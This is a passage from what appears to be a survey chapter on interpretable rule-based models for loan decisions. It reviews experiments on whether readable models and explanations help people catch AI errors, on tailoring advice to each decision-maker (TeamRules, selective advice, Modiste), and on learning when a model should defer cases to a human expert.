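Other recent work mostly improves the search. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) lists near-optimal small trees in order of quality, and its tests include a fairness objective. A lender could go down such a list and stop at the first tree that its officers find sensible and whose fairness gaps are acceptable. *Falling Trees* (2026) requires risk to fall steadily from one set of cases to the next, which also speeds up the search by letting the algorithm discard trees that break the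 pattern. It aims to rank cases by priority, which is separate from fairness between groups. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a 2025 method that uses column generation on a larger scale but combines its rules into a weighted sum, so an officer would have to add up many rules to get the answer.

These advances make it easier to find good short models and to see the alternatives, but they give little reason to revise the estimate that a tight fairness limit lowers accuracy by one or two points on the standard datasets. The work of Langlade and colleagues changes how a designer should interpret that estimate, because a gap in one rule set may come from choosing that set arbitrarily among many equally accurate ones. An officer's overrides can also bring back a gap that the rules had removed.

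## Whether readable models help people catch errors

A loan officer has to look at the whole model to spot that the FICO rules can penalise an extra satisfactory account, but officers mostly look at one applicant at a time. A readable model might let people predict its output for a case, notice when that output is wrong, and correct the model itself. Experiments show that people can predict the output of very small models, but provide little evidence that readability alone helps them notice errors. The best evidence for readable models comes from people who studied a whole model and then changed it.

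### Predicting the output

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. The model was a linear regression, which adds a fixed amount to the price for each unit of a feature. One version used only the number of bathrooms, at $350,000 each, and the floor area, at $1,000 per square foot. The other used six more features. Some people saw these amounts (the "clear" model), and others saw only the predicted price (the "black box"). Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and the two versions gave the same rounded prediction for nearly all of them. Any difference in what people did therefore came from how the researchers presented the model.

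In the first experiment, 998 people guessed what the model would predict before they saw its answer. Those with the clear two-feature model guessed best, while those with the clear eight-feature model did worst, even worse than people who saw no amounts.

In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), people could edit texts and see how a model's prediction and explanation changed. Afterwards they predicted its output only slightly better than chance, and the explanations didn't help, even for a linear model. A linear text model can have a weight for every word in its vocabulary, so publishing the weights doesn't make its output predictable to people. Neither experiment used rule sets, but the results suggest that an officer could learn to predict the FICO model's output but probably not that of a much longer model.

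### Noticing a wrong answer

Being able to predict the model did not help people catch its mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed people an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it far too high because it added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms. People who saw the clear model stayed closer to this price than people who saw the black box. On ordinary apartments, people followed the clear two-feature model no more closely than the eight-feature black box, although they would have done better by copying either model.

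The second experiment divided all prices by ten and gave the same result. The researchers suspected that the extra figures distracted people from the apartment itself. The clear model's disadvantage disappeared in the fourth experiment, which warned people that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. There was also no disadvantage in the third experiment, where people priced every apartment before they saw the model. The participants were members of the public, so professionals might do better.

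Other early experiments seemed to show that explanations improve decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, point out that the models in these experiments were much more accurate than the people. In one experiment on spotting fake reviews, people alone were correct on about 51.1% of reviews, the model on about 87.0%, and people with the model's help on about 74.6%. With a gap this large, anything that makes people agree with the model raises their accuracy, even if they trust it blindly.

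Bansal and colleagues therefore recruited 1,626 people for three tasks on which people and the model were about equally accurate. In two of the tasks, people judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive. In the third, they answered logic questions from an American law school admission test. Everyone who had the model's help saw its answer and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the reviews or a short argument for an answer to the logic questions.

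On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the model 84%. People who saw the model's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, which is complementarity because they did better than either alone. Those who also saw highlights for that answer were right 88% of the time. Explanations made no significant difference on this task or the other two.

Explanations of the model's answers changed which errors people made. On the beer reviews and logic questions, they made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The second effect is over-reliance, or following the model when it is wrong. On book reviews, however, explanations raised accuracy by about 5% when the model was wrong, perhaps because most people could see those mistakes for themselves. Highlights that one of the researchers chose by hand worked no better than automatic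 ones, so poor explanations weren't the only problem.

### When checking costs less than solving

People still have to read a review even when an AI highlights words in it. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people skip checking an AI's answer when checking takes about as much effort as doing the task. They tested this in five studies, in which 731 people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people also saw its path drawn on the maze, and whenever the suggestion was wrong, the path ran through a wall.

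The drawn path reduced over-reliance in mazes of 50 by 50 squares but made no clear difference in smaller ones. Written directions ("left, up, right") made no difference even in the largest mazes, because following them was hard work. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. Raising the bonus for a correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced over-reliance, so people seem to weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from it.

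*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues more generally that an explanation helps a human-AI pair achieve complementarity only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. For a single decision, it treats this as more important than whether the explanation accurately describes the model's reasoning. For example, a path through a maze proves the answer regardless of how the model found it, but an accurate list of weights may not help the person verify anything.

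Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from earlier experiments. In five, the explanation let people verify the model's answer, and in all five the person and model together did better than either alone. In 21, the explanation didn't allow verification and the pair didn't beat both. The pair did beat both in the remaining three, but it also did so when people saw the model's confidence without an explanation. Fok and Weld classified the explanations already knowing the results, so the list is consistent with their claim but doesn't really test it.

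A loan file can't prove that an applicant will repay, but an officer can check smaller things, such as whether the recorded debt is correct or whether the rules take account of a guarantor. Fok and Weld also warn that an officer may accept a wrong recommendation because the model's reason is plausible, or reject a correct one because the reason is bad.

This uncertainty makes over-reliance hard to define. Suppose two applicants have identical files and the model recommends approving both, but the first repays and the second defaults. Under the usual definition, an officer who approves both relied on the model appropriately for the first applicant and too much for the second. Fok and Weld would instead ask whether the officer followed the judgement, their own or the model's, that was more likely to be right given what anyone could know at the time.

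Newer experiments mostly fit their account. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) tested AI assistance for marking arousals (brief disturbances of sleep) in sleep recordings. People's F1 scores, which reflect both missed events and false alarms, were about 18% better with a transparent assistant than with an opaque one. The advantage was about 30% when they used the assistant for quality control. A scorer can probably judge the marked stretch of the recording directly. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) had people forecast bike demand, which nobody can check in advance. The average error was 108.75 with a transparent model and 115.90 with a black box, and the difference was not significant.

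### Asking for the person's answer first

Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, changed how people got the advice. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute for it. A simulated AI got the ingredient wrong in a quarter of the meals. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to give their own answer first and could then revise it, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it.

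When the AI was wrong about the ingredient, people who saw its suggestion immediately followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for the other three designs. They picked the right ingredient 8% of the time, compared with 27% for the other designs. People with no AI got 49% of these meals right, so wrong advice greatly reduced accuracy in every design. Those three designs did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than waiting.

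Overall accuracy on the ingredient was nearly the same, at 56% with immediate advice and 57% with the other designs. A gain of 19 points on a quarter of the meals should have raised overall accuracy by almost 5 points, so people must have done worse when the AI was right. The other designs replaced some over-reliance with under-reliance, which means rejecting correct advice. Such designs don't always reduce over-reliance. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three such designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations in psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence.

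### Explanations from language models

Language models can write a fluent explanation for almost any answer, right or wrong. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave 125 people eight problems each from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out its reasoning. Half of the answers were wrong. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow an explanation but usually couldn't solve the problem. The acceptance rates for wrong answers below are calculated from other figures in the paper.

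| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

People were least likely to accept wrong answers when they saw arguments on both sides. But their judgements were equally accurate overall when they saw the full reasoning, and with 25 people in each group, differences of a few points could easily be chance. These figures don't support Palod and colleagues' conclusion that only arguments on both sides help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

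*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a result similar to that of Bansal and colleagues. Written explanations helped people make better use of the advice on average, but did not make them better at spotting bad advice. Acceptance of correct advice rose from 69.9% to 74.6%, while people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%).

In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people read chains of reasoning that contained deliberate errors. Their trust depended mostly on whether they agreed with the answer, and people who missed an error kept trusting the model. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) reports a further problem in its title. If loan officers react the same way, they may neglect information from outside the file, which is their main contribution.

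Sources, which give readers something to check, seem to help people catch errors more than explanations do. Palod and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources made them rely less on wrong ones.

### Correcting the whole model

The people who priced apartments caught the bathroom error less often when they could see the model's amounts. The researchers had found the error by reading those same amounts. They saw that $350,000 per bathroom would produce unreasonable prices for some apartments and chose apartments that would expose the error.

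Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, describe a more serious error of this kind. In the mid-1990s, researchers trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived.)

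A different system, which learned readable rules, had found that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and this worked so well that their death rate fell below the average. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit might have sent them home.

The neural networks had almost certainly learned the same pattern. The researchers could have fixed it, for example by removing the asthma column, but they had no way to tell what else the networks had got wrong. Pregnant women, for instance, might also appear to be at low risk because they get extra care. The researchers chose logistic regression because they could change the weight for asthma directly.

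Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more accurate readable model on one of the same datasets, with 14,199 patients. It calculates a risk score by adding values from a separate curve for each feature and from a few charts for pairs of features. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression. It too had learned to predict a lower risk for patients with asthma, but an expert can delete or redraw the asthma curve without changing the others. The curves also showed a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably for the same reason, and the original study had missed both patterns.

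This is a case study, and no comparison group looked for the same problems in a neural network. An ordinary accuracy test can't confirm that the repair worked, because the patients with asthma in the test data also went to intensive care. A model that correctly treats them as high-risk will therefore look less accurate.

### Writing rules with experts

Experts can also contribute rules before the model is trained. Nair (2023), in *Co-creating a globally interpretable model with human input*, extends the integer program that learns rule sets by column generation. Every expert rule that the solver leaves out adds a penalty to the Hamming loss:

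penalty = c × (number of past cases) × (number of expert rules left out)

With 1,000 past applicants and c = 0.05, the solver drops an expert's rule only if doing so lowers the rest of the loss by more than 50. An expert who knows only part of a rule can supply a template, and a designer can make a rule compulsory if the law requires it.

Expert rules help most when data are scarce. Nair first tested the method on noughts and crosses, where eight rules define a win. With 5% of the data, the solver's own rules had a median accuracy of 59%, and adding all eight expert rules raised this to 100%. The second test was to predict 30-day survival for 1,783 intensive-care admissions with suspected sepsis. The expert rules hardly changed accuracy in this test, although the finished rule sets looked more like the experts' own.

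One of the sepsis rules predicts survival for patients who received two specific drugs. As with the asthma pattern, how ill patients were may be confounded with the care they got, so experts can introduce this kind of error as well as remove it. Experts are also limited to writing rules about facts in the data.

Correcting a rule has an advantage over overriding a single decision, because the correction applies to later cases. *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (2026) used corrections to 299 answers to write 24 small programs. On 1,201 new questions, the accuracy of calculated values rose from 84.6% to 92.6%. The study simulated the corrections by supplying the reference answers, so the gain might be smaller with real experts, who make mistakes.

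Changing a rule to correct one case can worsen the results in others. In one example from *PolicyGuard* (2026), a system for reviewing contracts, lawyers disagreed with a warning. The developers simplified the rule behind it, then tested the new version on the disputed clause and on several other kinds of clause. For another contract, the reviewers left the rule alone and recorded an exception. A lender could treat overrides the same way, changing a rule only when the officers' reason also applies to other applicants.

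Experts who check a model's claims don't always end up with the same rules. In *What Should an LLM Know?* (2026), specialists in software configuration checked 61 claims from a language model. They accepted 47, changed 8, rejected 1 and were unsure about 5. Two experts reviewed the same claims for one system, and one ended up with eight rules and the other with six. The method that used the checked rules was among the best on seven of eight datasets, but so was an automated method.

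People may also prefer their own rules to more accurate ones. Chen, Bai and colleagues (*Editable XAI*, 2026) asked 14 students to write rules for predicting income, house prices and heart disease. Most preferred rules that made sense to them over the more accurate rules they had as a guide, and many struggled to choose thresholds, such as the blood pressure that counts as high. The researchers then built a tool that can adjust the thresholds or reorganise the rules while staying close to what the user wrote. In a study with 43 people, those who could edit the rules understood the model better than those who could only read them. With the tool's help, people made fewer edits, and their rules came close to the best achievable accuracy while keeping much of their initial beliefs.

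## Fitting the rules to the person who will use them

Experts can add their own knowledge to a rule set by editing it. A designer can also fit the rules to one person automatically, using a record of which cases that person gets wrong and which advice they accept. These rules may be less accurate on their own than the best available ones but still lead to fewer errors when that person uses them.

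### Why the most accurate model may not help most

Suppose a loan officer decides on an application, sees the model's recommendation, and then either keeps the decision or switches. Let p be the probability that the officer accepts a recommendation that contradicts the decision. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2022), in *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings*, write the expected error of the final decision as:

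p × L(model) + (1 − p) × L(officer)

L is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one. The second term is the same whichever model the lender uses, so the best model for this officer has the lowest total of p × L(model) over all cases, called the acceptance-weighted team loss. An ordinary learning method counts every mistake equally, but a mistake adds nothing to this loss if the officer would never have accepted the advice.

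Subtracting L(officer) from the expected error gives the effect of advice on a single case, p × (L(model) − L(officer)). Advice can therefore help only when the officer is wrong, the model is right, and the officer might accept the correction, and it does harm when the officer is right, the model is wrong, and the officer follows the advice.

In an invented example, an officer assesses 100 restaurants and 100 shops, and accepts every recommendation about restaurants and none about shops. The table shows the number of correct decisions.

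| | Restaurants | Shops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Officer alone** | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| **Model A alone** | 70 | 90 | 160 |
| **Model B alone** | 85 | 65 | 150 |
| **Officer with model A** | 70 | 90 | 160 |
| **Officer with model B** | 85 | 90 | 175 |

Model A is more accurate, but the officer makes better decisions with model B. Model B's mistakes about shops don't affect those decisions, because the officer ignores its advice about shops.

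A model can also help by giving no advice on some cases. In the earlier example of 1,000 applications, the officer alone is right on 720, and the model would correct 150 errors but contradict 120 correct decisions. An officer who accepted half of each kind of recommendation would make 720 + 75 − 60 = 735 correct decisions, fewer than the 750 the model would make alone. If the model gave no advice on half of the 120 cases where it would contradict a correct decision, the total would rise to 765.

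Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020), in *Learning to Complement Humans*, had applied a similar idea to systems that ask for a person's input only on some cases. They trained the model to improve the combined performance of person and machine, so it concentrated on cases that people find difficult. In tests on scientific discovery and medical diagnosis, people and models together outperformed either alone. According to a summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, this kind of training matters most for simple models, which are bound to make some errors. A short rule set is such a model, so its designer has good reason to consider which cases it gets wrong.

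### How TeamRules learns rules for one person

Wolczynski and colleagues based an algorithm called TeamRules on the team loss. It needs past cases with known outcomes. The person decides each case, says how confident they are, and sees advice on some cases. The researchers record whether the person accepts advice that contradicts their decision.

A standard classifier then learns from these records to predict p for each case. Earlier studies found that people who are more confident in a decision are less likely to change it, and that their confidence is often a poor guide to whether they are right. The classifier therefore has to learn when people will accept advice, which may differ from when they need it.

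Next, a rule-mining program produces candidate rules, some recommending "yes" and others "no". In the tests on real data, each rule had at most three conditions. The finished model recommends "yes" if a case meets any of the chosen "yes" rules, and "no" if it meets only "no" rules. If a case meets none of the chosen rules, the person decides without advice.

The algorithm looks for the rules that minimise this loss:

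Σ [p × (1 if the answer is wrong) + α × (1 if the advice contradicts the person)]

The "answer" is the model's recommendation or, where it gives none, the person's own decision. The second part is a penalty for the time and effort the person spends dealing with a contradiction, even if they reject the advice. An α of 0.1 means ten contradictions count as much as one wrong decision.

Suppose α is 0.3 and a rule would correct one of the officer's errors. If p is 0.8, adding the rule lowers the loss on that case from 0.8 to 0.3. If p is 0.2, adding it raises the loss from 0.2 to 0.3, so it is better to give no advice, even though the advice would be correct. If α is 1, giving advice never lowers the loss.

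The search uses simulated annealing, which makes random changes and sometimes keeps a harmful one to avoid getting stuck, but becomes less likely to do so as the search goes on. It starts with no rules, so the person decides everything. In each of 500 rounds, it picks a case, favouring those that add most to the loss, and adds or removes a rule to fix that case. It then returns the best rule set it found. Unlike column generation, it gives no bound on how much better another rule set could be.

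Once the person starts using the rules, TeamRules also withholds a recommendation if the predicted chance that the person will accept it is below 50%.

### Results with simulated partners

The tests of TeamRules used simulated partners instead of people. On the FICO credit data, the simulated partner was always right on some applications and right half the time on the others. A "rational" partner accepted advice only where its own accuracy was low, and an "irrational" one only where its accuracy was high. A "neutral" partner accepted advice mostly where its accuracy was low, but also accepted some where it was high. In the main tests, TeamRules had exact information about which advice the partner would accept.

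Wolczynski and colleagues compared it with two other rule learners. Bayesian Rule Sets (BRS) uses no information about the person and gives advice on every case. HyRS was designed to replace part of a black-box model with rules. The researchers put the person in place of the black box, so HyRS used the person's past decisions but not information about which advice they accept. The table shows the final error rates on two of the five datasets when contradictions carried no penalty. The staff dataset, about employees leaving their jobs, is fictional, and its test set had only 78 cases.

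| Data and partner | Partner alone | TeamRules | HyRS | BRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FICO, rational** | 22.9% | 11.1% | 14.4% | 10.0% |
| **FICO, neutral** | 22.9% | 21.1% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| **FICO, irrational** | 22.0% | 22.0% | 25.2% | 41.2% |
| **Staff, rational** | 37.3% | 10.1% | 8.3% | 14.4% |
| **Staff, neutral** | 37.3% | 36.4% | 36.2% | 38.1% |
| **Staff, irrational** | 35.1% | 35.1% | 40.9% | 43.5% |

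With rational partners, BRS had the lowest error on three of the five datasets, including FICO. Someone who takes only the advice they need benefits most from accurate advice on every case, and trying to learn when to withhold it only introduces mistakes. With irrational partners, TeamRules added nothing. These partners were always right on the cases where they would accept advice, so it was best to give none, and BRS nearly doubled the error rate on FICO.

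The neutral partner is probably the most realistic of the three. With this partner, TeamRules reduced errors by only 0.1 to 1.8 percentage points across the five datasets, so its main advantage is that it avoids harm. This advantage grew when contradictions were penalised, because BRS kept giving advice regardless. A version of TeamRules that had to give advice on every case did no better than the normal version at any penalty level, and often did worse.

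Acceptance is harder to predict in practice than it was with these partners, so the researchers repeated the FICO test at an α of 0.3 with acceptance models trained on fewer and fewer observations. TeamRules generally still beat HyRS when the acceptance model was 60% to 85% accurate, depending on the partner.

### Making advice convincing

In the first version of TeamRules, p did not depend on the advice. *The Value of AI Advice* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2024) adds a confidence figure to each recommendation the person sees and lets p rise with it. The figure is the rule's precision, the share of past cases meeting the rule for which its recommendation was right. The term (1 − p) × L(officer) now changes with the choice of rules, so it has to stay in the loss. The algorithm can then select a rule that is convincing enough to change the person's mind over one that is right slightly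 more often. The new loss can also give missed positives and false alarms different weights.

The researchers again simulated the partners, but based how they accepted advice on earlier experiments with people. In one test, a simulated doctor was right about heart disease in 83% of cases, and the most accurate rules were right in 78%. Giving advice from those rules on every case made the doctor's decisions worse, even with no penalty for contradicting the doctor. TeamRules improved the decisions when the penalty was low and avoided the losses when it was higher.

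In one case study, the doctor was right about 90% of men and 60% of women, but was 97.5% confident about every patient. When TeamRules contradicted the doctor, 65% of its advice was about women, although most of the patients were men. The doctor was nearly twice as likely to accept its advice about women as to accept advice from the most accurate rules.

A second case study treated a missed case of heart disease as three times as bad as a false alarm. TeamRules led the doctor to correct 70% of the missed cases, compared with 26% for the most accurate rules. It also led to so many false alarms that total errors rose by 17.6%. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much worse a missed case actually is than a false alarm.

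In the same case study, when TeamRules contradicted the doctor, it was right only 35% of the time, but its average stated confidence was about 87%. A rule's precision is calculated over all the cases that meet its conditions, including the many where the doctor agrees with it. A doctor who is usually right will disagree with the rule mostly when the rule is wrong. A designer could use the same records to calculate a more helpful figure for the doctor, which is how often the rule is right when the two disagree.

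### Replacing some of a biased person's decisions

Neither version of TeamRules includes a fairness constraint, and weighting by acceptance could make unfairness worse. If an officer won't take advice about applicants from one group, p is low for those applicants, so rules that correct the officer's errors about them do little to improve the algorithm's objective.

*Augmented Fairness* (Wang and Saar-Tsechansky, 2020) lets short rules make some of the decisions outright, so it does not rely on the person accepting the rules' advice. The person decides every case that meets none of the rules. The method needs the person's past decisions and the true outcomes of a small sample of cases, which it picks where its current rules are most uncertain. It then produces a range of rule sets that trade off error against bias, measured as the gap between groups that equality of opportunity requires to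 be zero.

On the Adult income data, one rule set reduced this gap between men and women from 18 percentage points to 4, while the error rate rose from 16% to 17%. It changed the original decisions as follows:

- Predict a high income for a wife with at least ten years of education whose education level isn't "some college", or for anyone with a PhD and at least 13 years of education.
- Otherwise, predict a low income for a divorced person whose highest qualification is from high school.
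- Otherwise, keep the original decision.

Readers can see that "wife" stands in for sex, and that the first rule doesn't help unmarried women unless they have a PhD. Knowing the outcomes of 10% of cases worked nearly as well as knowing them all. But the "decision-maker" in these tests was a simple statistical model, so the tests don't show how a real officer would behave once a set of rules made some of the decisions.

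### Giving real people advice only some of the time

Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, tested selective advice on 1,096 online participants. Each participant estimated, for each of 50 American defendants, the risk that the defendant would violate the terms of pretrial release. An algorithm also estimated the risk. A second model, trained on 6,250 earlier estimates by 250 other people, used the case and both estimates to determine whether to show the participant the algorithm's figure. Participants could then revise their estimate.

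The table shows the accuracy of the final estimates and how often people whose estimate differed from the algorithm's adopted its exact figure. The quadratic score is 1 minus the squared error, and the linear score is 1 minus the error. The algorithm alone had a quadratic score of about 0.80 and a linear score of about 0.60.

| When people saw the algorithm's estimate | Quadratic score | Linear score | Adopted it |
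|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | 0.560 | – |
| Always | 0.770 | 0.578 | 31% |
| At random | 0.755 | 0.578 | 68% |
| When the trained model chose to show it | 0.781 | 0.622 | 74% |
| Only when it was closer to the truth than theirs | 0.825 | 0.653 | 72% |

Choosing when to give advice worked better than always giving it, even though participants saw the algorithm's estimate for only 37% of defendants. The last row is an upper limit, because nobody can know in advance which estimate is closer to the truth.

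With the trained policy, the human-algorithm pair beat the algorithm alone on the linear measure but lost to it on the quadratic one, so whether the policy achieved complementarity depends on the measure. The linear result is weak evidence because about a third of the defendants violated their terms, so someone who answered 0% every time would score about 0.67, more than any group in the table. Answering 30% every time would score about 0.78 on the quadratic measure, the same as the group with the trained policy. The participants were members of the public, and judges might respond differently.

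Among people who saw advice at random times, those who saw it less often were more likely to adopt it (a correlation of −0.23). Noti and Chen call this the scarcity effect. Chance determined how often people saw advice, so the frequency probably caused some of the difference in adoption. The scarcity effect may also explain part of the gap between 31% and 68% in the table, though their design can't separate it from other causes.

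Constant advice also made people imitate the algorithm. The algorithm never estimated 0%, and people who always saw its estimates almost never did either. People without advice estimated 0% for 10.5% of defendants, and these estimates were more accurate than their estimates overall. With the trained policy, people did so for 11.0% of defendants, so they kept this advantage over the algorithm.

The effects on fairness were mixed. Compared with constant advice, the trained policy cut false alarms from 38% to 23% but raised missed violations from 42% to 51%. In every group, participants' errors were harsher on Black defendants. Noti and Chen's measure of this disparity was 0.145 with the trained policy, 0.152 with constant advice and 0.094 with no advice. The algorithm itself had the highest disparity, although it had no information about race.

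### When acceptance depends on the amount of advice

The scarcity effect complicates the team loss because TeamRules predicts p for each case separately. If people accept more advice when they get less of it, p also depends on how many other cases come with advice. An estimate of p made while people get constant advice may then no longer hold once the advice becomes selective.

It may also change in different directions for different people. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), 455 participants made eight personal finance decisions. Some received AI advice on all eight. Others knew the AI would advise selectively and received no advice on two randomly chosen decisions. The researchers compared how often the two groups accepted advice on the last two decisions, where everyone received it.

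Among the 115 people who rated their own financial skills highest, selective advice raised acceptance from 38% to 53%. Among the others, acceptance fell from 73% to 68%, a drop that could be due to chance. The advice was always sound, so its accuracy can't explain the difference. But the comparison group twice got a recommendation where the selective group got silence, and it named a particular good option even if the person had already picked another good one. Some of the self-rated experts may have grown tired of these pointless suggestions, so the result doesn't establish that silence itself helps.

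*When not to help* (2025) explores the same problem in a simulation where too much advice wears down a person's engagement. A policy that gave no advice in familiar situations led to 91% correct decisions, compared with 85% for constant advice and 77% for no advice at all.

### Learning each person's needs during the work

A designer can avoid modelling acceptance separately by measuring the effect of advice directly. *Should I stay or should I show?* (Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often people get each kind of case wrong with and without advice. The difference reflects both the quality of the advice and people's willingness to take it. The paper's policy shows advice where the expected reduction in errors is largest, up to a fixed budget, and never where advice is expected to increase errors.

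In a test of the policy, 545 people classified either noisy photographs or emails that might be fraudulent. On the photographs, people were right 80% of the time if the policy decided when to show advice and 77% if they decided for themselves. On the emails, the figures were 82% and 83%, a difference that was not significant. People followed the email advice 96% of the time when they had asked for it but only 85% when it appeared automatically. The policy had learned from other people's decisions, so it fitted an average person.

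*Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies*, by Bhatt, Chen and colleagues, presents Modiste, a tool that learns a separate policy for each person for choosing among several kinds of help. It starts with no information about the person. For each new case, one version uses the most similar cases the person has already done to estimate their error rate with each kind of help. It usually picks the kind with the lowest estimated error rate, but sometimes tries one it has less data on.

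In the first experiment, 30 people identified animals in 100 pictures, either alone, with a model's prediction, or with a summary of other people's answers. The researchers had corrupted the pictures so that each kind of help was better for different animals. By the last ten pictures, people using this version made fewer errors than people who always had the same kind of help or were given a policy based on a majority of earlier users. Only five people tested each policy, and the task strongly favoured switching between kinds of help.

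The second experiment used 60 exam questions in mathematics, biology, computer science and American foreign policy. Its 50 participants answered alone or saw answers from an early GPT-3.5 model. People made fewer errors with Modiste than when they worked alone, but no fewer than when they always saw the model's answers, because those answers helped most people on most topics. Modiste did learn to withhold the answers from some people who were good at mathematics, where the model was weak.

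Modiste requires feedback on whether each answer was right before it selects help for the next case. A lender may wait months to learn whether a borrower repays, and never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. It would therefore have to use past applications with known outcomes to train a policy for selecting help.

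## Handing cases to a person: how deferral is learned and how it fails

Under deferral, the model decides most applications alone, so the result depends on which ones it hands to the officer and how well the officer decides them.

### From a confidence threshold to a comparison

The simplest deferral rule uses the model's confidence, which is the probability it assigns to the answer it predicts. A lender could keep the model's decision whenever its confidence is at least 80% and hand every other application to an officer. This works well if the officer is right on 80% of applications of every kind, because the model then decides exactly when it is at least as likely to be right as the officer.

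Most officers are better at some kinds of application than at others. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove that the rule with the fewest expected errors compares the two for each case. It defers when:

P(person is right | x) ≥ max P(y | x), over the possible answers y

Here x stands for the recorded facts, so the right-hand side is the chance that the best possible model is correct. The left-hand side can be higher because the person may know things that aren't in x.

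A lender that defers cases based only on the model's confidence can miss the cases where a person would improve most on the model. In an invented example, a lender has 100 applications from new businesses and 100 from farms, and a loan officer has time to review 100 of them. The model is right on 55 of the new businesses and 75 of the farms, while the officer would be right on 57 and 95. The model is less confident about new businesses, so a confidence threshold sends those to the officer and gains 2 correct decisions, whereas sending the farms would gain 20.

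Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, give the example of a melanoma detection model that is poor at recognising the unpigmented kind. A rule that defers whenever the model is too uncertain would pass those patients to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising this kind, the model should decide despite its uncertainty.

Their method, which they named learning to defer, trains the model and the deferral rule together to minimise this loss:

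Σ [(1 − s) × L(model) + s × L(person) + s × γ]

For each case, s is 1 if the model defers and 0 if it doesn't, and γ is an optional penalty for using the person's time. The older approach, rejection learning, replaces L(person) with a constant. Madras and colleagues prove that the two approaches are equivalent if the person's loss is the same on every case.

One test of the method used the COMPAS data and a simulated person who had extra information but made random mistakes about younger defendants, and who was less accurate overall than the model. The trained rule deferred more often on older defendants, and the best combinations of person and model were more accurate than either alone. With rejection learning, handing over the first 10% of cases helped little more than handing over the last 10%.

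The test was generous in giving the simulated person extra information that no judge has. That information was whether the defendant had gone on to reoffend violently, which is part of the outcome the model was trying to predict.

### What deferral can gain

Suppose a model working alone is right on 850 of 1,000 applications. A deferral rule picks out 200 on which the model would be right only 60% of the time. The table shows the number of correct decisions if the officer is right on 70% or 62% of those 200.

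| | Model alone | Officer right on 70% | Officer right on 62% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **800 kept by the model** | 730 | 730 | 730 |
| **200 deferred** | 120 | 140 | 124 |
| **Total** | 850 (85%) | 870 (87%) | 854 (85.4%) |

If the officer is right on 70% of the deferred cases, deferral raises overall accuracy by 2 points. At 62%, the gain is only 0.4 points, and below 60% the lender would do better with the model alone. The lender can't infer the officer's accuracy on deferred cases from the officer's average over all applications, because the deferred ones may be hard for people too.

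Deferral also uses only one of the two judgements on each case. Suppose the model has one yes-or-no signal about each applicant, the officer has another, and applicants repay exactly when the two signals match. If each signal is equally likely to be yes or no, predictions from either one alone are right half the time, and so is any rule for choosing between them, but someone with both signals would always be right. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) gives a similar example, in which deferral stays at 50% accuracy and a model that takes the expert's information as an input does better.

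### Adding a "defer" class

A designer could train an ordinary model, train a second model to predict when the person is right, and compare the two. Mozannar and Sontag point out that the first model is then fitted partly to cases the person will handle anyway, which is especially harmful when data are scarce. In 200 simulated problems with linear models, training the two parts together raised accuracy by 6.4 points on average.

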